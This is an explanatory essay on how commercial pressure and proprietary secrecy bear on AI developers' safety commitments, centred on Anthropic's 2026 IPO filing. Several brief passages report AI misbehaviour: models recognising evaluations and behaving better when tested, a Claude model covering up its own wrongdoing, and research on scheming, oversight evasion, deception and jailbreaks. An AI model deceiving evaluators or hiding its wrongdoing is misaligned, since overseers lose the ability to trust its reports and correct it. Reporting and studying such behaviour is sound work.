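# Commercial incentives of AI companies that advocate safety and keep their methods proprietary

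## What is the conflict, and which companies does it concern?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, fund research into preventing one, and urge governments and competitors to be more cautious. These companies also sell AI systems and keep much of how they build them secret. Their commercial interests can support safety, since sales pay for safety research and customers may prefer a model that behaves predictably. The two can also conflict, for example when a precaution would delay a product or when outsiders want to inspect a method that a company keeps secret for its commercial value.

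Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both seeks investors and warns of AI's dangers in its prospectus, the disclosure document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The cover of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (filed 26 October 2026), gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Inside, the company tells investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. An existential risk is one that threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared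 with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June.

The length of such a list proves little by itself. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to go public commonly disclose many risks, and a full list helps to defend them if shareholders later sue. The risks Anthropic listed are less common. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a "race to more autonomous AI", even though it admits that safety may fall behind what the models can do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the filing too mild. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down both the danger and its own readiness to make real sacrifices for safety,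 so as to sound like a normal company. The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

### What a frontier developer sells and what it keeps

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It mostly sells access to its models, without giving customers the models themselves. Customers pay a subscription or a price per volume of text, send requests to a data centre where the model runs, and receive its answers.

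A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer gives up control over who uses it and for what, but may still keep the training data and methods private. Proprietary techniques are the training methods, data, weights and engineering knowledge that a developer owns and does not release.

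Trade secret law protects much of what these companies keep proprietary. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A rival that works out the same method independently may still use it. Anthropic tells investors, CBS News reported, that state-backed hackers, its own staff, or applicants with false identities might gain access to its proprietary information. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training their own model on the answers the company sells, a method called distillation.

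Secrecy also has a safety use. If a model could help someone build a weapon, keeping its weights private prevents that person from running it without the developer's safeguards. It also protects the developer's income, so outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which purpose mattered more.

### The founding argument

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely, and then set up a direct competitor. People who fear a technology need a reason to build it, and the reason here has four steps: safety research requires frontier models, frontier models require capital, capital requires revenue, and revenue requires something that rivals cannot copy. The founding texts of OpenAI and Anthropic support the early steps, and later texts add the need for revenue. The last step is an inference from the business model.

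Anthropic's longest argument is that safety research needs access to frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Anthropic adds that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access would not be enough, because studying a model's internal workings or retraining it requires the model itself. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, but its main reason was influence rather than access to models for research. Its 2018 Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to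 be effective in addressing the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

A critic can accept that someone must study large models and still deny that the researcher must build them. Outsiders can examine and retrain open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also deliberately does some of its own safety work on small models. In 2023 it planned to train deceptive tendencies into systems too weak to do harm and study them. The best reply is that a new danger would appear first in the newest model, and four months may be a long time if progress is fast. That supports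 giving safety researchers access before release, but it does not settle who should own the model.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet depends on that condition, but a strong new competitor may itself bring powerful AI sooner by raising the pace that everyone else has to match. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this was a difficult trade-off, and that it had to avoid a scenario in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. OpenAI's Charter addresses the same problem with a commitment that, if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI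 will stop competing with it and start assisting it.

Few dispute that frontier models need capital. OpenAI expected in 2018 to need "substantial resources", and Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025, according to a leaked draft reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It is less clear how much of that capital safety research requires. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites Anthropic's own figure that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. The figure covers only one week and depends on what the company counts as safety. Anthropic has long held that some research serves both safety and capability, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes the model safer and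 easier to sell. A defender would add that safety researchers need the finished model to work on, and that the 6% leaves out the computing power used to make it. Even so, the figure suggests that most of the research budget goes to capability.

Askell and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI (2024) argued similarly in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the success of its for-profit business would leave its nonprofit better funded. Donors, governments or patient investors could in principle supply the money instead, though none has yet matched what the market provides. The more serious objection concerns how revenue affects the people who depend on it. In *Anthropic*, a page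 of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself, all of whom will face enormous pressure to accelerate. He argues that if Anthropic claims it will resist this pressure, it needs to justify that claim at length. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which mentions corporate governance only in passing.

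The final step, from revenue to secrecy, follows from ordinary competition. If every rival could offer the same model, the price would fall towards the cost of running it, leaving no money to develop the next one. The companies give a different reason for withholding their methods. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on capabilities because it does not want to speed up their progress, and OpenAI says in its Charter that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Commercial and safety motives would both lead a company to withhold its methods, so the withholding is not evidence of which motive is at work. Some businesses also don't need secrecy. A company with large income from elsewhere can afford to give a model away, and a developer might compete on trust. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported a view close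 to the second from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that companies want models they can control and understand. If he is right, a developer could publish much of its safety work without losing its customers.

### What Anthropic's staff wrote in 2022

A year before Anthropic launched Claude, its researchers described the commercial pressure in general terms in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model's overall performance improves smoothly with more data, computing power and size, which makes the investment less risky, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters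 and 80% at 175 billion.

Arithmetic is harmless, but the same could happen with a dangerous skill. Users can also ask a model about anything, so some abilities stay unknown until someone types the right request. The video game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. A developer may therefore deploy a system without fully knowing what harm it can do. Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep developing and deploying such models anyway, for economic, scientific and prestige reasons. They listed safety concerns as a possible barrier, along with high costs, scarce engineering talent and the lack of standards for responsible release. They also recommended policies to improve developers' incentives.

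International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* names seven co-founders as members of Anthropic's controlling body, and all seven co-wrote the paper. The paper analyzes the whole industry, not Anthropic's own conduct. But it shows that the founders understood the pressure before they had a product to sell, so the present conflict is hard to attribute to naivety.

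### Sincerity, incentives and verification

People who argue about these companies often treat three separate questions as one: whether the companies' leaders mean what they say, whether their incentives reward the right conduct, and whether anyone outside can check their claims.

The evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about safety is mixed. The company's founders left OpenAI over safety, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that its leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, charges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression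 that they would not push the frontier, then released models that did so without acknowledging a change of policy. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, and that ten days later Anthropic released what it called its best model yet. The timing is awkward, but the release does not contradict his call, since Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

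OpenAI faces a similar charge. Fortune (2026) reports that the company changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and, in the 2025 form, removed the statement's last reference to safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still refers to safety elsewhere.

Incentives would matter even if every leader were sincere. The harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which makes it what economists call an externality. Firms normally pay for some of that harm through insurance, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also concedes that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without such constraints, as Yeni Şafak reported. In the September draft of the same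 filing, however, it claimed that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture, according to The Straits Times. Both claims can be true of different safety measures. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, while a six-month delay for further tests is mainly a cost to the company.

The conflict is strongest where a company that earns nearly all its revenue from AI might have to gather evidence against its own business. In *Core views*, Anthropic allowed for a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop very advanced systems. It said its job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others, and that it should act as though this scenario might be real until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

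The less the public can verify a company's safety claims, the more it has to rely on the company's character. Anthropic itself admits in its draft prospectus, as Hindustan Times reported, that models may notice when they are being evaluated, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Outsiders are in an even worse position because they lack the weights, the training data and most of the internal results. An honest company can be mistaken about its own models, and without access outsiders could not tell such a mistake from a deliberately false assurance.

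### Six developers compared

The conflict takes a different form in each company. The Business Times reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call in September, but did not name Meta's head among them. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI says that it wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed, and also that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, adds in *Our principles* (2026) that there may be periods when serious safety problems have to be solved, together with governments, before the work proceeds.

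| Company | Safety advocacy | Secrecy | Source of money | Ownership, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns of existential risk; called for an industry-wide slowdown | Weights closed; capabilities research generally unpublished | AI sales; investors | Listed public benefit corporation; founders and a trust hold control |
| OpenAI | Supports coordinated slowing when needed | Main models closed; some smaller open-weight models | AI sales; investors | Unlisted public benefit corporation under a nonprofit; listing postponed |
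| Google DeepMind | Its head joined the September call | Main models closed; smaller open-weight models | Google's advertising and cloud business | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | Not named among those who joined the call | Has released both open-weight and closed models | Advertising | Listed; founder holds voting control |
| xAI | Elon Musk backed the call | Main models closed; some older weights released | SpaceX; AI sales | Part of SpaceX, listed since June; Musk holds control |
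| Safe Superintelligence | Launched in 2024 with safe superintelligence as its only goal | Had released no model by 2025 | Private investors; no product at launch | Unlisted start-up |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit.

These companies differ more in how much they depend on AI revenue than in how secretive they are. Anthropic earns substantially all its revenue from AI, so a long pause would threaten the whole company, while Google and Meta could rely on advertising in the meantime. Advertising revenue makes it easier for them to be cautious but doesn't give them a reason to be. Safe Superintelligence tried to do without revenue altogether, which avoids pressure from customers but makes it dependent on its investors' patience.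 xAI's parent, SpaceX, rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so it earns money from the growth of an xAI competitor whose call for a slowdown Musk endorsed.

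## How does a developer make money from what it keeps secret?

Anthropic sells answers, an approach it calls its "pay-for-intelligence" model, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reported. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising tier, sponsored answers or audience product in the prospectus. The company took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, with about $3.8 billion coming from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the filing.

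A secret method can raise a developer's income by making its model better. Suppose a researcher finds a way of generating practice problems that makes a model much better at repairing software. The developer uses the method to train its next model, which finishes jobs that other models fail at, so customers send the developer more work and accept a higher price. They receive the repaired code but not the weights or the training recipe. Once a rival's model can do the same jobs, customers can compare prices, and the developer has to charge less or improve its model again.

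A method can also make the same answer cheaper to produce. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Much of that fall may reflect higher sales, since the cost of training a model does not rise with each new customer. But any better engineering that contributed to it is hard for rivals to copy, because a customer who reads an answer learns almost nothing about what it cost to produce.

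### How developers protect their methods

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. The company must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. A training recipe that improves a model and that only a few employees can read would probably meet both requirements. A court can then order a thief to stop using the recipe and to pay damages, which it can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious.

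The Act bars theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but it expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it), so it gives no monopoly over the idea.

The requirement of reasonable measures also affects safety work, because a company that shows a method to outside researchers without a confidentiality agreement weakens its claim to have protected it. The company can still allow outside inspection under such an agreement, but the law gives it a reason to keep the findings private. The Act also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover an employee who is worried about a danger that breaks no law.

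Employees know much of what a developer keeps secret. Knowing which experiments failed, for example, can save a rival months of work. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the companies rely on confidentiality agreements and limit what each person can see. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to take documents or reveal a specific recipe, but the engineer keeps the general skill gained from using that recipe.

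Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI also accept terms of service that forbid using the models' answers to develop competing models. WIRED reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute was about what OpenAI was using Claude for, which is hard for outsiders to establish because a safety test and a test of a competing product can involve the same questions.

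Developers also limit what customers see of a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. The trace is valuable training material for a rival because it contains a worked solution as well as the result. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic showed the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but moved to summaries with its Claude 4 models three months later.

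Unlike trade secret law, a patent would let a developer stop rivals who find the same method on their own. In exchange, the developer has to describe the method well enough for other specialists to use it, and the patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing. If rivals catch up within a few months anyway, publication may do the developer little harm by then. The bigger problem is that the developer cannot enforce a patent until the office grants it, often years later, when the method may be obsolete. The developer would also have to show that a rival used the method, although the rival keeps its training secret. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether a training method counts as one.

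### Distillation

A rival can get around several of these protections by becoming a customer and training its own model on the answers it receives, a method called distillation. This saves the rival some of the cost of working out what good answers look like, even though it never sees the original weights or training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was disguising its access to them. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to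 DeepSeek. Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from partners, but it did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had answered an earlier charge about its R1 model in material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, although its web data might contain text those models had written. That reply does not address what Anthropic alleged five months later. Critics of the accusers pointed out that American developers had trained on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

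Even if the numbers are right, they do not measure how much the three companies gained. DeepSeek's alleged share was about 1% of the total, which is small by the standards of model training, though a small set of well-chosen examples can be useful. The commercial worry is that distillation lets a cheaper model do the same work sooner. If a developer spends billions of dollars learning how to train a skill and a rival acquires most of that skill for the price of a few million answers, the developer has less time to recover its money.

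The developer also earns money while others copy its model through distillation, because they have to pay for the model's answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) called distillation's contribution to Anthropic's revenue an unresolved question. Anthropic has worked to limit the practice but gave no figure for it in the amended prospectus. Some of its reported growth could therefore come from customers who are training models to replace Anthropic's.

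It is unclear how far the law can help a developer against distillation. A developer can sue a customer for breaching its terms of service, but that is difficult when the customer is abroad and used a false name. Under trade secret law, a distiller could argue that studying purchased answers is reverse engineering, and the developer could reply that opening accounts under false identities is misrepresentation. For now, developers rely mostly on detecting and closing suspicious accounts.

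### How long a lead lasts

The value of a secret depends on lead time, which is how long rivals take to match a developer's model or method. Epoch AI estimates a lead of about four months over open-weight models, based on the abilities of whole models. A single method can stay secret for longer if rivals reach the same level another way, or for less time if a researcher who knows it changes jobs. A developer's lead over other closed models may also be shorter. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

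AFP also reported from the prospectus that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old. It is unclear whether this means the second or the third quarter of 2026. The share could be high because customers pay for the newest abilities, which would suggest that old secrets lose their value quickly, or because Anthropic replaces its models often and moves customers to each new version. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many customers would have left if Anthropic had kept selling the old model without releasing a successor.

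Prices give better evidence. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 to 50 cents, between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

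Customers still pay extra for a model they consider better. At Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic, however, received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If both figures cover the same month, customers paid on average at least roughly twice as much for Anthropic's models as for the platform's other models to process the same amount of text. One platform may not represent the whole market, but the pattern fits customers using cheap models for routine work and paying more for difficult work.

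Falling prices don't have to reduce a developer's income if usage grows fast enough. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said usage is growing so fast that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI. But that spending could go to another company. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

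Lead times could grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer with the best model could use it to find the next improvement before its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan and including a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This figure counts code rather than discoveries, so it does not show that Anthropic's lead is growing. If the plan worked, a secret would be worth much more than the income from one model, because it would also help the developer find the next secret.

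### What it costs to publish a method

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might withhold a method that would make everyone's models safer. Suppose a line of models earns $1 billion a month while it is ahead and $0.2 billion a month once rivals catch up. A new method improves both the models' abilities and their safety. The lead lasts four months if the developer keeps the method secret, but only two if it publishes the method at launch.

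| Month after launch | Revenue if it keeps the method secret | Revenue if it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 4 | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

Publishing shortens the developer's lead by two months, and each month of lead brings in an extra $0.8 billion in revenue, so publishing costs it $1.6 billion. If publication would let other developers prevent $10 billion worth of harm, and 5% of this benefit reached the developer that found the method, for example through fewer accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation, that developer would gain only $0.5 billion. On purely commercial grounds, it would keep the secret, although the public would be much better off if it published. Part of the developer's $1.6 billion loss would not be a loss to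 society, because the money would go to customers through lower prices or to rivals through sales. At a 5% share, the safety benefit would have to exceed $32 billion before publishing became profitable for the developer.

The example overstates the loss in some respects. It counts lost revenue, but a developer that loses sales also spends less on running the model. If running the model took half of revenue, the lost profit would be $0.8 billion. Customers also don't all leave in the month when a rival catches up, because they have built software around the model and trained their staff to use it. According to Financial Express, more than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, and using both makes it harder to leave. If the method would have leaked by the end of the third month anyway, publishing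 it would have shortened the lead by only one month.

Many safety methods give a developer no commercial lead. A test that detects whether a model is deceptive, for example, may not help anyone build a more capable one, so the developer loses little by publishing it and may find it easier to recruit researchers or win customers' trust. Publishing conflicts with commercial interest when a method improves both safety and capability.

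In the example, a developer that published after four months would lose nothing, because its lead would already have ended. This suggests that the commercial incentive favours delaying publication more than permanent secrecy. A delay is harmless if the danger is years away, but it defeats the purpose of publishing if rivals are releasing models with the same flaw in the meantime. A method that also improves the developer's next model stays valuable for longer, which gives the developer a reason to keep it secret for that long.

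The example also leaves out what other developers do. If all of them published, each would lose some of its lead but gain the others' methods, and they might all save money on research. Each would do better still by reading the others' work and publishing nothing. An agreement to publish could solve this problem if the companies could check that everyone kept to it, but it is difficult to check whether a company is withholding a method that no one else knows exists. The example also leaves out the risks of publishing, since some methods would help people who want to misuse a model. Finally, a developer that expected to lose its lead at once might never have paid for the research that led to the discovery.

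### The bills that revenue has to cover

Anthropic's real revenue is several times larger than in the example. *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, in The Standard, cites the company's amended prospectus of 2 November for revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Quarterly figures in an American prospectus are normally unaudited, unlike the annual accounts.

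The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Backers had lent Anthropic money through notes that can convert into shares. These notes rose in value as the company did, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026), and the accounts treat the larger debt as a loss even though no cash left the company.

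Anthropic has obligations to suppliers of about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year on average. The National Law Review (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts.

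Anthropic can withdraw from some of the contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch note that, from 2027, it can end its SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice. Under other contracts, it has to pay whether or not it uses the computers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

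These obligations make caution more expensive. If Anthropic delayed a new model for three months to run more tests, its older models would keep earning money but gradually lose customers to newer rivals. Meanwhile, the company would still be paying for computing capacity it had bought on the assumption that sales would keep growing.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and raised $107.3 billion in November from the public offering and a private sale of shares. Together that would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over, so the company could afford a delay of several months. A delay would threaten the growth on which its contracts and share price are based, and a much longer one would also threaten its ability to pay for its commitments in later years.

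Reliance on a small group of customers adds to the pressure. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Sacra (2026), an investment research company, reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so the concentration may be easing.

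### Amazon and Google as owners, suppliers and sellers

The customer figures understate how much Anthropic depends on a few companies. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). At least one of the three must have handled 16% or more of revenue. Anthropic reports no customer above 10%, so it evidently counts the businesses that buy through a marketplace as its customers, rather than the marketplace's owner.

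A business that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Amazon for the computers that train and run Claude. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic, so it benefits if the sale raises Anthropic's value. Google also sells access to Claude, supplies Anthropic with computers and owns shares in it. Both companies compete with Anthropic by developing their own AI models.

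| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Further investment promised, with conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Stake estimated by Bloomberg | About 9%, plus notes convertible into another 11% | At least 6.6% |
| Minimum computing purchases by Anthropic | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |

The figures in the table come from Hindustan Times and predate the November share sale. The Tech Portal reported that each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Rijo found that Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2026 than from its advertising business.

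The marketplaces bring Anthropic customers it would struggle to reach alone, and they charge a fee on those sales. Business Standard reported that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales in 2025. It may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all sales partners grew by $2.7 billion, and its marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion. The cloud companies received at most about 36 cents per dollar of sales, a figure that assumes none of the fees went to other partners.

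Anthropic's weights run in data centres that belong to competitors, so it needs contracts and technical safeguards to keep them secret from its own suppliers as well as from thieves. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and might favour their own models. It adds that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming". Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they can still influence Anthropic because they control computers it uses and access to customers.

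It is less clear how the cloud companies would use that influence. As shareholders, they would lose from an accident that destroyed Anthropic's reputation, so they have a reason to support precautions. As suppliers and sellers, they earn more when customers use Claude more. *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* (2026), an opinion article in Singapore's *The Business Times*, argues that the cloud companies can profit whichever model a business chooses, while Anthropic and OpenAI cannot. If so, the cloud companies could tolerate a pause by Anthropic more easily than Anthropic could, provided customers moved to another model on the same cloud.

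The links could also spread losses. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Share prices would fall, companies would struggle more to repay their debts, and suppliers would not receive revenue they had counted on. Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic would lose value just as the two companies lost its payments for computing.

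### OpenAI's position

OpenAI faces similar pressure, but outsiders know less about its finances because it has not published a prospectus. The available figures are mostly unaudited and come from its own statements or press reports. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, when Anthropic made its first operating profit, and that OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to about $750 billion through 2030. That figure is a plan OpenAI could reduce, whereas Anthropic's $447.5 billion for roughly the same period is in signed contracts, so the two figures do not show which company has the heavier burden.

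OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Advertising income depends on how many people use a product, and a popular product can keep its users for a while after a rival releases a better model. Advertising might therefore make OpenAI less dependent than Anthropic on staying ahead, but it would also give OpenAI a reason to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, and Altman called going public this year "ill-advised". Until it lists, OpenAI will have to keep relying on private investors to pay for its losses, and those investors can see accounts that the public cannot.

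## What do these companies publish, what do they withhold, and do their reasons hold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much of what they learn about how their models behave, but little about how they build them. Anthropic has reported cases in which a Claude model covered up its own wrongdoing, but the company doesn't publish the size of its models or the computing power it uses to train them. Commercial and safety motives could both explain this pattern, but they are easier to separate by looking at specific decisions and types of knowledge.

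### The record by type of knowledge

Alignment research is work on making a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and interpretability research is the study of the computations inside a model. A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to act. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026.

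| Type of knowledge | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Papers, some with code | Papers, including a 2025 study on training models not to scheme | Papers, and a 2025 overview of its approach to safety |
| Interpretability research | Papers on Claude; software for studying open-weight models | Papers; small research models | Papers; Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for its open-weight Gemma models |
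| Evaluation tools | Petri, which simulates conversations to find misbehaviour | HealthBench, a test of medical answers | Tests of whether a model could evade oversight |
| Behaviour specifications | Claude's constitution | The Model Spec | Shorter guidelines for the Gemini app |
| System cards | Long cards for its main models | Cards for most major models, but none for GPT-4.1 | Shorter cards; the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late |
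| Training data and recipes | General description | General description | General description |
| Safeguard details | Types of safeguard and some test results | Types of safeguard and some test results; open-weight models that classify harmful text | Types of safeguard, with fewer test results |
| Weights | None | Two gpt-oss models | Gemma models |

The three companies often publish alignment research in enough detail for others to try the same methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on public safety tests, and used the results to improve their next proposals. The best methods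 greatly reduced the misbehaviour while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on tests the agents had not used in their search.

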